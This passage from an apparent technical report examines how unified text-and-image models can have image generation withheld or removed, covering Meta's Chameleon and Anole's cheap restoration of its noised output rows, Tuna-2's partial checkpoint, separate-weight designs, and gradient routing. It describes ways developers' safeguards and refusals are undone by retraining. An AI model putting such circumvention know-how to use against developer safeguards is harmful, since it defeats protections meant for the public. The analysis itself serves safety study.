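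Later research suggests that some knowledge transfers between generating pictures and interpreting them. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) describes teaching a model 56 new concepts by training it on one of these abilities, then testing the other. Training on generation produced about 36% of the interpretation skill that direct training would have, and training on interpretation produced about 54% of the generation skill, although the margins of error overlap. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites work that found transfer varied by concept. These experiments involved adding knowledge, but if removing it works similarly, a developer who removes a concept through text could expect only part of the effect to reach the pictures.

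Benchmarks of finished models also show a gap between text and images. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that can both interpret and generate images. GPT-5 produced unsafe output in 26.4% of text-to-image tests, compared with 6.2% of tests with text output. For Janus-Pro the figures were 64.1% and 50.3%. The picture and text tests covered different lists of harms, so the prompts may account for part of the gap.

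Refusals in shared weights can also weaken when someone trains the model for another purpose. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* compares the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two models that extend it to image generation. On malicious requests for text, the original had a safety score of 0.981 out of 1, against 0.514 for BAGEL and 0.660 for Tar-7B. If adding image generation can weaken refusals as a side effect, a downloader who wants to remove them can probably do so easily by retraining the model.

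### Unlearning, and what it does to reading

A developer who uses unlearning trains the backbone until its internal states no longer lead to the unwanted pictures. An outsider who refits only the output rows would still have a convex problem to solve, but even the best rows would perform badly because the states would no longer contain enough information about the next patch. The outsider would have to retrain the backbone's layers, which is a much larger job with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

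Researchers have mostly tried to erase particular concepts. *Obliviate* (2026), for instance, concerns erasing concepts from models that generate images one token at a time. Aerni and colleagues warn that methods focused only on how a concept appears in text may not suppress it in images. Erasing image generation as a whole is a different task, and attempting it in a shared-token model risks damaging the model's ability to read pictures.

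In an experiment published in ICLR Blogposts, researchers further trained all the parameters of an image-generating version of Chameleon on text alone. The model could still turn text into text but lost its other abilities. The researchers weren't trying to make it forget images, but a developer who used the same method for that purpose would end up with little more than a text model.

The training of Apertus 1.5 suggests a gentler approach. In the first stage, the model learned to predict text, image and audio tokens. In the next two stages, it still received images and audio as input, but only its text predictions counted towards the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first stage covered 806 billion tokens and the next two about 3.2 trillion.

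This didn't make the model worse at understanding pictures. In a preliminary study on a model with 3 billion parameters, the Apertus researchers found that ignoring image predictions in the second stage was the best single setting for understanding pictures, and that counting them equally with text was far worse. The first stage still helped. Increasing it from zero to about 57 billion image tokens raised the model's score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 0.67 to 0.71. A developer who only wants a model that reads pictures well may therefore have a reason to teach it to predict them first.

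The later stages stopped rewarding Apertus for predicting image tokens but did not penalise it for doing so, and some of the ability may remain in the backbone. Xu and colleagues write that predicting only text in these stages prevents the model from generating anything else, which is true of the published model because it has no rows for image tokens. An outsider who added 131,072 new rows and fitted them on the frozen states might get recognisable pictures or only noise, depending on how much the model retained from the first stage after training on the next 3.2 trillion tokens. The project publishes its training code and data, so outsiders have what they need to test this.

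## Two Meta releases of shared models without full image generation

Meta has twice prepared to release a model that uses one backbone for both text and images, each time with part of it disabled or removed. It published Chameleon in June 2024 with image output disabled, and by July a small group of outside researchers had restored it. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta and two universities announced that they would publish a newer model, Tuna-2, with some of its layers missing, and said that a short period of retraining would repair it. Repairing Chameleon took very few resources, but what Tuna-2 will need is still only a prediction.

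### What Meta released in June 2024

When Meta introduced Chameleon in May 2024, it described a model that could take in and produce any mixture of text and images. A month later, it publicly released "key components" of the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions under a research-only licence (Meta, 2024). The released models accepted text and images but returned only text. Meta had also given them safety training.

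In a brief explanation, Meta wrote that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but recognised "that risks remain", and that it was not releasing the Chameleon image generation model "at this time". It named no particular harm. It hoped the released models would encourage other researchers to design new methods of detection and mitigation.

Image generation was the only ability in the announcement that Meta said it was withholding. Meta promised to release the weights of JASCO, a text-to-music model, for non-commercial use. It also announced AudioSeal, a watermarking tool that helps detect AI-generated passages within longer speech recordings.

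Chameleon generates text and images with the same parameters, so the "image generation model" was not a separate program like Muse Image. Meta must have withheld an intact copy of those parameters, the small parts used only for image output, or both.

### Whether the files included the image decoder

Generating images with the release required an image decoder as well as a working backbone and output head. The announcement does not list the contents of the download, but later work by outsiders makes it almost certain that the decoder was included.

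Chern and colleagues, who restored the image output in July, trained fewer than 40 million parameters, all in the output head, and describe no work on a decoder. A decoder from another model would not have helped them, because a decoder works only with its own codebook. Code 512 might stand for a patch of blue sky in one tokenizer and a patch of brown hair in another. According to Chan and colleagues, Meta trained Chameleon's tokenizer from scratch on a closed collection of licensed images, so other developers probably had no matching decoder.

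*TokBench* (2025), a benchmark of image tokenizers, is further evidence that Chameleon's decoder was available. It scored pictures that Chameleon's tokenizer had encoded and then reconstructed, which requires the decoder. It looked particularly at whether text in the pictures stayed legible. At 256 by 256 pixels, the average accuracy for text was 2.9% after reconstruction by Chameleon's tokenizer, compared with 93% after plain resizing. Chameleon's best result in the benchmark was 23.5%. These losses occur in the tokenizer, so they limit every picture Chameleon makes, however well someone restores the rest of the model.

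The tokenizer may reproduce people better than text. Chan and colleagues note that its training put extra weight on faces and prominent objects to try to reproduce them more faithfully. If this worked, Meta's files included a decoder suited to pictures of real people, which are among the pictures that worry developers most.

Meta could have left the decoder out without harming the released model. Perhaps it included the decoder simply because an encoder and decoder are trained together.

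### Abnormal values in the output head

The published Chameleon could not generate images, although its files seemed to contain everything it needed to do so, and users raised this on the model's GitHub page. The group that restored image generation later explained in an ICLR Blogposts article how it had narrowed down the cause by elimination. The model described photographs well, so the encoder and the backbone's layers had to be working, which left only the output head.

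The researchers plotted this matrix as a heat map. The rows for image tokens looked clearly different from the rows for text, as if someone had added noise to them. The difference disappeared after the researchers retrained the image-token rows.

Meta's June announcement does not explain the values or mention any change to the published weights. A deliberate edit is the simplest explanation. Safety training on text alone would probably have left the image rows largely unchanged, because image tokens receive almost no probability in a written answer, and so almost no adjustment. The explanation isn't certain, because optimisers can magnify very small adjustments.

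If Meta did add the noise to stop the model from generating images, it altered about 0.5% of the smaller model's parameters and left the backbone unchanged. This preserved the model's ability to interpret images, which was the purpose of the release, but it also left the knowledge needed to generate them in the published files.

### Anole and its four GPU-hours

Chern and his three co-authors named their repaired model Anole. They retrained the image rows on 5,859 pictures from an art subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. The run took around 30 minutes on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, or about four GPU-hours. If renting one of these GPUs costs two dollars an hour, the run cost about eight dollars.

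At 1,024 codes per picture, the set supplies about 6 million codes, or roughly 730 examples for each of the 8,192 image rows. The total is less than a millionth of the data Meta used to train Chameleon.

The figure of four GPU-hours covers only the successful run. It leaves out the researchers' failed attempts and the skilled work of finding the faulty rows and writing training code, for which they relied partly on a contribution by other programmers to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Other people don't need to spend even the four GPU-hours, because the group published the repaired weights together with its code and data. Anyone who wants a version of Chameleon that generates images can download one.

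Chern and colleagues evaluated Anole by inspecting its output for prompts such as a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant, dinosaurs strolling through Times Square, and three stacked cubes with a different colour and letter on each. They also asked for answers that mixed text with images, the kind of output Meta had described in May. Anole produced an illustrated recipe for eggs and an introduction to the Armenian city of Gyumri with images between the paragraphs.

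The researchers judged the pictures to be of high quality and close to the instructions, but their paper includes no image-quality scores or numerical comparisons with other models. The examples are good evidence that the model could generate images again, since a model with a broken output head could not have drawn a recognisable croissant. The researchers chose which pictures to print, though, so the examples are weak evidence about quality.

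The paper also offers no measurements for its claim that Anole kept Chameleon's ability to handle text and interpret images. This claim is less doubtful, because the training did not change the backbone or the text rows. The repair could harm a written answer only if the restored image codes took probability that should have gone to words.

Meta had given the released models safety training, but Chern and colleagues did nothing comparable for the image output they restored. They disclosed this, limited Anole to research use under Chameleon's licence, and asked users to be cautious and report worrying behaviour. They did not test how readily Anole would draw sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. Any refusals Anole inherited came from a release meant to produce only text, and Aerni and colleagues' experiments with Janus-Pro suggest that such refusals may carry over poorly to pictures.

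### What the follow-up experiments found

The 2025 article in ICLR Blogposts describes what happened when the researchers varied the size of the model, the training data and the parameters they retrained. They call the larger model in these tests 30B, but Meta lists it at 34 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters retrained | Training pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Image rows only | 4 photographs of faces | The model could also draw camels, dogs, valleys and wine glasses |
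| 7B | Image rows only | 30,000 | No noticeable improvement over Anole |
| 7B | Image rows only | A further 100,000, made with the image generator Midjourney | Better faces and waterfalls, but the model still ignored parts of prompts |
| 30B | Image rows only | About 6,000 | Richer detail than the 7B model, and a GenEval result about 10% better |
| 7B | All | About 6,000 | Striped images |

A model that draws camels after training on four faces must have already learned what camels look like. That information is probably in the frozen layers, because each image row represents only a small patch and not a whole object such as a camel.

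The experiments with more data support the same conclusion. Training on five times as many pictures did not noticeably improve the output rows, as it should have if they were the main store of the ability. Once the rows fit the backbone's internal states well, more pictures can't add anything that the states lack.

The remaining errors fit this account. When prompted for a city at night with pavements and pedestrians, the retrained model drew the city but left out the pedestrians, and when prompted for a person holding a guitar, it left out the guitar. The model was consistently good at some subjects, such as animals, and consistently poor at others, including some that appeared in the new training pictures. It did not become noticeably better at reproducing even the Midjourney pictures it had trained on. The researchers concluded that training the rows could draw out what the backbone already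 contained but could hardly teach it anything new.

Model size mattered more than data. With the same training procedure, the 30B model included details that the 7B model missed, such as a sunset or rising smoke. The better a shared-token model is at generating images before suppression, the more an outsider is therefore likely to recover by refitting its rows. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show how steeply the recovered quality rises with size.

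In one picture of dinosaurs in Times Square, undertrained rows produced a dividing line across the middle, with similar dinosaurs above and below it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the order in which the model writes its codes, row by row from the top.

### Retraining the whole model

When the group first retrained all the parameters, using the same pictures and procedure that had worked for the rows, the model produced only stripes. About 6 million codes are very few for adjusting 7 billion parameters, and every adjustment could disturb layers that already worked. The failure doesn't show that the backbone lacked the ability to draw, because it drew well when the researchers left its parameters unchanged.

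In a later attempt, the training loss fell from about 5 to 0.005 while the generated pictures became chaotic. A loss of 5 means the model typically gave the correct code a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, which is normal for pictures because many patches could plausibly come next. A loss of 0.005 corresponds to a probability of 99.5%. The next patch in an unfamiliar picture can hardly be that predictable, so the model had probably memorised its training pictures.

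The researchers blamed the loss function, which scores one code at a time rather than the whole picture. They added a term that compares the whole generated picture with the original, and the results became more varied and stable. Retraining all the parameters eventually brought the 7B model's GenEval score above 0.39, which the group described as comparable to that of the 7B Chameleon that Meta had not released.

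This is the group's only direct comparison with the model that Meta withheld, and it concerns the more difficult method. The article does not report how much computing the full retraining used, or a GenEval score for the version that took four GPU-hours. That version produced recognisable and often attractive pictures, but how far they fell short of Meta's own is unknown.

Retraining the backbone can also remove abilities the model already had. When the group trained all the parameters on a mixture of text-only and text-to-image tasks, the model could still write text and generate and describe images, but it could no longer place images inside a written answer. An outsider who restores an ability this way has to choose training data that preserves the model's other abilities.

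A score of 0.39 was modest even for the time. *Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) lists a score of 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator that Stability AI made available for download in the same month that Meta released Chameleon. A person who wanted to make harmful pictures in 2024 had better tools than a repaired Chameleon, so Anole probably added little to the danger. It matters more how little work the repair took, because a shared-token model that generates much better images could have the same weakness if its developer altered only the output rows.

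### How Tuna-2 draws

Tuna-2, which Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, shares its backbone between text and images but has no image tokens, image encoder or image decoder. It cuts a picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches and converts each patch directly into a vector that the backbone can process alongside words. A 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 patches, the same number as in Chameleon, but Tuna-2 doesn't round them to entries in a codebook.

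The backbone started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. It has a language head that generates text and a flow-matching head that generates images. The flow-matching head works on pixels, and it is a diffusion head because flow matching is closely related to diffusion.

During training, the software mixes a real picture x₁ with random noise x₀:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

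At t = 0 the result is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished picture. The backbone and the flow head together receive x_t and the text prompt, and they predict the clean picture, x̂. The software converts this prediction into a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy picture should change:

v = (x̂ − x_t) / (1 − t)

The loss is the average squared difference between v and the true velocity, x₁ − x₀. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and moves in small steps from t to a slightly later t′:

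x_t′ = x_t + (t′ − t)·v

For example, a pixel might have a true brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixed value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. If the model correctly predicts 0.8, the velocity is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, and a step to t = 0.5 brings the pixel to −0.1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.2, which is halfway between the noise and the finished value.

The backbone takes part in every one of these steps, so it contributes much more to image generation than the frozen backbone in MetaQueries, which only guides a diffusion model that could already generate images. Tuna-2 doesn't need the flow head to write text, though, because it uses the language head for that. Meta could in principle have published everything except the flow head, and the resulting model would probably still have been able to interpret images and write text, but the researchers planned a different release.

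### A checkpoint with missing layers

In the project's README, Liu and colleagues wrote that "organizational policy constraints" prevented them from releasing the full weights. They planned instead to publish a "foundation checkpoint", with a small number of layers missing from both the backbone and the flow head but everything else intact. They promised that users could restore the model "to full quality" by briefly retraining it on their own data.

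This plan counts as withholding because the files would lack some parameters, but it would not affect only image generation. Text and images both pass through every layer of the backbone, so a checkpoint with parameters missing there would probably be worse at writing text and interpreting images, as well as at generating them, until someone retrained it. Chameleon, by contrast, worked well for text from the day it was released.

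The README doesn't describe the policy or give a safety reason for removing the layers. Image safety is an unlikely motive because the researchers said they were already retraining the missing layers on external data and hoped to release the complete weights as soon as possible. If Meta had been worried about outsiders generating pictures, the complete model would have raised the same concern. The replacement layers would differ from the originals mainly in their training data, and Meta had trained the originals on 550 million image-text pairs from an in-house collection. The policy may therefore concern the company's data or its production models, though this is an inference from the retraining plan and Meta has not confirmed it.

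Whatever the reason for omitting the layers, a developer who advertises a quick repair isn't relying on their absence to prevent image generation. The plan is still useful evidence, because the model's developers believed that outsiders could replace parts of a shared backbone with few resources.

### Whether brief retraining would work

There are good grounds for taking the researchers' prediction seriously, and also for wanting a test. Replacing a layer is a larger job than refitting output rows. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of about 230 million parameters each, so one missing layer would contain about seven times as many parameters as Chameleon's image rows. It would also lack the mathematical convenience of the rows, for which training has a single best loss to approach. But a transformer tolerates gaps better than one might expect, because each layer adds a correction to the state it receives:

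h_next = h + f(h)

If someone removes the layer, the next one receives h without the correction f(h). When the correction is small, the later layers can work mostly as they did before.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues tested this tolerance in open-weight language models. They chose a block of layers to remove by measuring how similar the layers were to one another, then used a small amount of further training to repair the damage. On common question-answering tests, some models did nearly as well with up to half of their layers removed. The researchers did not replace those layers, whereas a Tuna-2 user would train new ones, which ought to make a full recovery easier.

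The result applies only partly to Tuna-2. Gromov and colleagues measured answers to questions, and a model might answer questions well while producing blurred or distorted pictures. They also chose layers whose removal should do little harm. The README does not identify the layers that would be missing from Tuna-2, and some layers' corrections matter far more than others'. The result is even weaker evidence about the flow head, which has no counterpart in a text model.

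Liu and colleagues originally trained the full model for 300,000 steps on 64 nodes, the servers in a computing cluster. With eight GPUs in each node, a common arrangement, that would be 512 GPUs. They then trained it for another 50,000 steps on material that included 13 million examples of conversations about images and about 2 million examples of image editing. Relearning a few layers should take far less training, since the surrounding layers already work and provide a strong signal about what the missing ones should do. The README doesn't give a figure for this "brief" retraining.

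Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well the repair works. The scores in the Tuna-2 paper are for the intact model, and the promise in the README comes with a training guide but no results. A useful test would compare the original and repaired models on the same image and text benchmarks, and report the data and computing used for the repair. The Anole group came closer to this with Chameleon but also lacked a full comparison.

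It is also unclear whether the checkpoint ever appeared. In early May 2026, the README listed partial weights for Tuna-2 and its predecessor Tuna, along with the fully restored weights, as planned releases. In late May, SourcePulse's *tuna-2*, a third-party summary of the repository, still described the reduced checkpoint as forthcoming. The repository already contained code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

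### The video weights

Meta's researchers held back more of their video model. In the README, they again cite policy constraints and offer neither a reduced checkpoint nor a promise of restored weights. They did publish the complete code for training and running the model, and presented it as a starting point for anyone who wanted to train their own. The configuration they pointed to is for a 2-billion-parameter version.

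Recovering Tuna's image output from the planned checkpoint would require retraining a few layers of an otherwise complete model. For video output, Meta published the code but no trained video parameters, so an outsider has to supply the videos and computing for training. The code saves engineering work, which can be a large part of the expense for a small team, but the cost of training probably still makes video generation the most expensive to recover of the abilities Meta held back in these two projects.

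## Unified models that keep image generation in its own weights

Some models process text and images in one sequence, so that words and image patches influence one another at every layer, but use separate weights for text and images. The developer of such a model can delete the image weights and publish the rest, which is impossible with Chameleon. How clean the deletion is depends on how the published weights were trained, especially on whether training on image generation ever changed them.

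### One layer of a mixture-of-transformers

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024) named this design in *Mixture-of-Transformers*. They examined a Chameleon-style model that also handled speech and found that its internal states for text, images and speech clustered in separate regions, even though all three passed through the same weights. They took this as a sign that the three kinds of data need different processing, and gave each its own weights.

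Suppose the sequence holds the words "draw a red cube" followed by 1,024 image tokens, and token i enters the layer with state x_i. The layer then performs four steps.

| Step | Calculation for token i | Weights if i is a word | Weights if i is an image patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a query, a key and a value | q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i | Text W_Q, W_K, W_V | Image W_Q, W_K, W_V |
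| 2. Gather information from the sequence | a_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j | None | None |
| 3. Convert the result and add it to the state | h_i = x_i + norm(W_O a_i) | Text W_O and norm | Image W_O and norm |
| 4. Process each token by itself | y_i = h_i + norm(FFN(h_i)) | Text FFN and norm | Image FFN and norm |

FFN is the feed-forward network, which holds a large share of a layer's parameters, and norm is a small rescaling step with a few parameters of its own. The number α_ij sets how much token i takes from token j:

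α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

Here d is the length of a query, and the sum covers every token that i can attend to. In step 2, a patch of the cube's surface can use information from the word "red" because the model compares the patch's query with the word's key. Words and patches exchange information only in this step, which has no trained parameters.

Each token still passes through a single set of weights, so the model uses no more computation per token than an ordinary transformer of the same width. But it stores a second version of nearly every matrix, and a third if it handles speech. Only the tables with one row per vocabulary entry are shared, and a developer can delete their image rows separately.

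Liang and colleagues designed their model to need less computing for training. With 7 billion parameters in use per token, it matched an ordinary transformer on Chameleon's task with 55.8% of the computing. When they added speech tokens, it matched the ordinary model's speech results with 37.2%. In smaller models of 443 million parameters, results got worse whenever any two of the three kinds of data shared weights.

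They also tested how much of the layer needs separating. Separate feed-forward networks brought most of the gain. Separate query, key and value matrices then saved about another third of the computing for images and a tenth for text, while separate norms made almost no difference. A developer interested only in efficiency might therefore separate only the feed-forward networks. The attention matrices would process both words and image patches, so the developer could not delete them.

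### What is left after the deletion

When a sequence contains only words, no step in the table uses an image weight. A developer can therefore delete the image weights without changing how the model computes a written answer, and doing so shrinks the download by about half.

Liang and colleagues divided the weights by type of token, but images supplied by the user and images generated by the model use the same type, so both pass through the image weights. Deleting those weights removes the model's ability to read images as well as generate them, leaving a text-only model.

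BAGEL, the open model with weak text refusals, avoids this by dividing its weights by purpose. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniSpace* that BAGEL represents pictures in two ways. It interprets them using tokens from a vision encoder trained to capture meaning, and generates them using compressed features from an autoencoder, which keep the fine detail. The two pathways interact through attention. About 7 billion of BAGEL's 14 billion parameters are specific to generation, so deleting them would leave a model half the size that can still interpret pictures.

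### How image training reaches the text weights

Although the weights are separate, Liang and colleagues trained them all together from the start, and image errors can change the text weights through the calculation in step 2.

Suppose the model is learning to draw the cube and gets a patch wrong. Part of the patch's information came from the word "red", in the form α_ij v_j, and v_j is the product of the text matrix W_V and the word's state x_j. Training adjusts everything that contributed to the error. If δ_i is the slope of the image loss with respect to a_i, the slope for the text matrix W_V includes the term

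α_ij δ_i x_jᵀ

This adjustment is zero only if the patch doesn't attend to the word or the error doesn't depend on what the word supplied. The text matrix W_K receives a similar adjustment, and so do the text weights in all earlier layers, because they produced x_j. In the last layer, the text feed-forward network and the text matrices W_Q and W_O receive no adjustment, because no image token uses their results.

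Joint training adjusts the text weights so that they represent a scene in a form that helps the image weights draw it. Once the image weights are deleted, the published model can't generate images, because nothing left in it converts a hidden state into an image patch. But its text weights may still produce keys and values suited to an image generator, which would help anyone training a new one.

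Joint training can also affect behavior unrelated to image generation, and BAGEL's weak refusals may be an example. BAGEL writes its answers with the weights that a developer would publish, so deleting the generation weights would not fix the refusals. Image generation may not be the cause, though, because BAGEL's training also included much unrelated material.

A developer could treat the text keys and values as fixed numbers whenever an image token uses them, so that image errors adjust only the image weights. Freezing the text weights altogether has the same effect and is simpler, and several groups have done that.

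### Adding image weights beside a language model that does not change

*LMFusion* (Shi et al., 2024) adapts a finished language model instead of training a new one from scratch. It keeps the weights of Llama-3, Meta's text model, frozen for text and adds parallel image modules, which are trained by diffusion and have their own feed-forward layers, norms, and query, key and value matrices. *X-Fusion* (2025), which describes LMFusion as concurrent work, also puts a separate set of vision weights beside a frozen language model. In both designs the new weights are used to read images as well as generate them, so deleting them would leave a developer with the original text model.

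Freezing protects the weights, but image tokens could still change the model's text if text tokens could attend to them. *Exploring the Deep Fusion of Large Language Models and Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a design that prevents this by letting image tokens attend to text tokens but not the reverse. The text tokens' keys and values therefore stay the same through all the denoising steps, so the software computes them once and reuses them.

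Amazon's *Mural* (Jain, An and colleagues, 2026) is a larger system of this type. It pairs a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a trainable image side of about 7 billion parameters. In every layer, the image side has its own norms, attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and feed-forward network. Two more matrices carry picture features in and out, and the autoencoder from the image generator FLUX.1 converts between features and pixels. The developers trained the image side only on captioned pictures, totalling about 2 trillion tokens.

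The frozen half of Mural is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba has already published, so Amazon would release nothing new if it released Mural without its image side. Those weights were finished before the image training began, so they cannot contain any trace of it, and no benchmark is needed to confirm this.

Jain and colleagues also trained a copy of the same language model on pictures without freezing it, using the same data and method. Within the first 2,000 of about a million steps, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen to the level of guessing. Developers who train one set of weights for both purposes have to keep training it on text to prevent this.

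A frozen language model can contribute a lot to image generation. Mural was trained only on English captions, yet it draws from prompts in Hindi, Chinese and Italian because its frozen language model can interpret them. When prompted for a large animal that is a symbol of national pride in Thailand, it drew an elephant after the language model had reasoned about the prompt in writing. Mural scored 0.85 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt specified. The published half of such a model shows no trace of the image training, but it has much of the knowledge that an image generator needs, as Pan and colleagues' experiments with MetaQueries also suggested.

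### Integral

Mural's image side is as large as its language model. Integral, which researchers at the South Korean company Naver and the university KAIST presented in November 2026, has a far smaller one. It adds image generation to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reads text and images, with 0.89 billion generation-specific parameters, and keeps Qwen3.5-9B frozen throughout (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026, *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations*).

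The saving depends on using one representation of pictures for both reading and drawing, which is hard because the two tasks need different information. In the 27-block vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, the early blocks retain colour and texture, while the later ones increasingly keep only what the picture means. The last block's output is enough for reading a picture, but drawing one also requires the colour and texture. When Kim and colleagues trained a vision encoder to reproduce pictures from its last block, its deeper layers became more like its first, and it captured meaning less well.

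They therefore left the encoder alone and collected information from its whole depth. A small added network, which they call Abstraction Fusion, takes the encoder's input features and the output of all 27 blocks and combines them, position by position, into a code z of 256 numbers. A projector converts z into the vectors that the language layers expect from the original encoder. A pixel decoder converts the same z back into a picture. The training loss covers both uses:

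L = L_rec + λ_sem L_sem + β L_KL

L_rec measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original, and L_sem measures how far the projector's vectors are from those the unmodified encoder would have supplied. L_KL keeps the values of z in a range that a diffusion-type model can handle. Kim and colleagues set λ_sem to 5 and β to one millionth. The rebuilt pictures scored 32.2 decibels on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel comparison in which higher scores mean greater accuracy, against 31.1 for the FLUX.1 autoencoder that BAGEL and Mural use.

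The second new component does the drawing. The language part of Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers. An ordinary mixture-of-transformers would pair nearly every one with an image layer, but Integral adds a generation block only after every fourth, eight in all. To draw the red cube, Qwen3.5-9B first processes the prompt. The generation side then starts from random noise in place of z, and each block updates its state g:

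g_b = G_b(g_{b−1}, u_b(c), t), for b = 1 to 8

Here c is the prompt, t is the amount of noise left, and u_b(c) stands for the keys and values that Qwen3.5-9B has already computed at the matching layer. The block computes queries from its own state and attends to those keys and values as well as its own. After the eighth block, a small prediction head determines how to change the noisy z. This cycle repeats until the noise is gone, without the noisy values ever entering Qwen3.5-9B, and the pixel decoder then produces the picture.

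Kim and colleagues compared the eight-block version with a full version that had 31 blocks. After 50,000 training steps, the eight-block version scored 0.41 on GenEval and the full version scored 0.39. Each denoising step took 16.1 milliseconds in the eight-block version and 52.0 in the full one. The results below are for Integral after further training, which included examples of image editing.

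| Test | What it measures | Integral | BAGEL | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, colours and positions | 0.88 | 0.82 | Tuna-2: 0.87 |
| GenEval++ | The same with harder prompts | 0.743 | 0.371 | GPT-4o: 0.739 |
| DPG-Bench | Long, detailed prompts | 84.76 | Not listed | Tuna-2: 86.54 |
| ImgEdit-Bench | Editing on instruction | 3.50 | 3.20 | GPT-4o: 4.20 |
| WISE-Verified | Knowledge of the world, with written reasoning first | 0.788 | 0.628 | Nano Banana Pro: 0.876 |

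Integral beats BAGEL wherever both have a score, with roughly an eighth of BAGEL's generation parameters. It trails Tuna-2 on long prompts and the best closed systems on editing and knowledge. Its count of 0.89 billion generation parameters appears to leave out the pixel decoder, which has another 475 million, so the comparison with BAGEL slightly favors Integral. A developer who wanted to withhold everything used only to produce images would remove about 1.4 billion parameters.

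### Whether Integral still reads as well

The model's text answers to text questions can't have changed, because the language layers are frozen and receive nothing from the generation side. Its image understanding could have changed, because Integral feeds the language layers z instead of the original encoder's output. Kim and colleagues ran 20 image-understanding benchmarks before and after this change, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on average.

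Individual scores rose or fell slightly. The score on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, rose from 73.2 to 73.5. Scores fell from 88.1 to 87.3 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, and from 69.3 to 67.9 on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception. The same method kept 99.2% on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, but the OCRBench score dropped more, from 83.2 to 80.8. No other sizes were tested, and two models are weak evidence for a trend, but a developer with a small model has more reason to measure the loss.

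A developer who releases only the reading half of a system like Integral can avoid even this loss. The new code z exists so that reading and drawing can share it. Kim and colleagues mention that this lets the model read its own generated pictures without first turning them into pixels, but that doesn't help a release that cannot draw. The developer can restore the original encoder path and publish Qwen3.5-9B unchanged.

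If the developer leaves the new encoder path in, the release exposes the code z in which the withheld generator works. That code keeps enough detail for a decoder to rebuild a photograph closely, and anyone could train a new decoder for it by passing ordinary photographs through the published encoder. The same is true of any release of UniSpace that can read images, because this 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-transformers model reads and draws through a single visual representation. Its developers could withhold the decoder and the generation weights, but not the encoder.

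Weights that were never trained for image generation can still carry more visual detail than they normally output. Yan and colleagues took SigLIP2, a vision encoder trained to capture what pictures mean, and replaced its first layer, which turns patches into vectors, with random numbers. They kept every later layer frozen. A decoder could then rebuild pictures from the last layer more accurately, at 24.66 decibels instead of 20.96. The original first layer had led the network to discard detail that the later layers could carry.

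Kim and colleagues' own comparisons support this. They trained generators of the same design for 50,000 steps on different image codes. The generator using z scored 0.41 on GenEval, and the one using the FLUX.1 autoencoder scored 0.18, although both codes rebuild images about equally well. Guidance from a model that can see, instead of a text-only one, raised the score by 0.13 with z and by 0.01 with the autoencoder. A frozen model that already reads images well makes image generation easier to learn, no matter who trains the generator.

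### Steering an ability into chosen parameters

All the designs so far decide in advance which tokens go through which weights. Another line of research starts from an ordinary shared network and controls which parameters store what the model learns. If everything the model learns about a subject goes into a known set of parameters, the developer can delete that set after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by masking the training signal. Training normally sends each error backwards through the network and adjusts every parameter that contributed to it. Gradient routing leaves the forward calculation alone but blocks the backward signal at chosen points. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the software computes

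a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but lets no error signal through. The sum always equals a, so the model's predictions stay the same. The errors flow back only where m is 1, and the mask can differ for each piece of training data.

Their first demonstration is also the only experiment in this line of work that comes close to image output. A small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from those numbers. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 into the last 16. They trained another decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same output every time. The test shows that routing can confine visual information in a toy network that has no language model and doesn't generate new pictures.

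Their largest experiment used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens linked to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those units. The deletion raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two examples. The loss on web text ended only 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on biology stayed 0.18 above. The method worked, but a developer would have had to repair the model before releasing it.

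Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the procedure so that the deletion does less harm. They set aside some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer. Text on the unwanted subject can update only those parameters. They switch those parameters off for text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text whose subject is uncertain trains the whole model in the usual way.

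They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Training on everything else became 6% less efficient. When they retrained the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to return to the original level, as many as a model needed that had never seen biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles internal states after training, needed 13 million.

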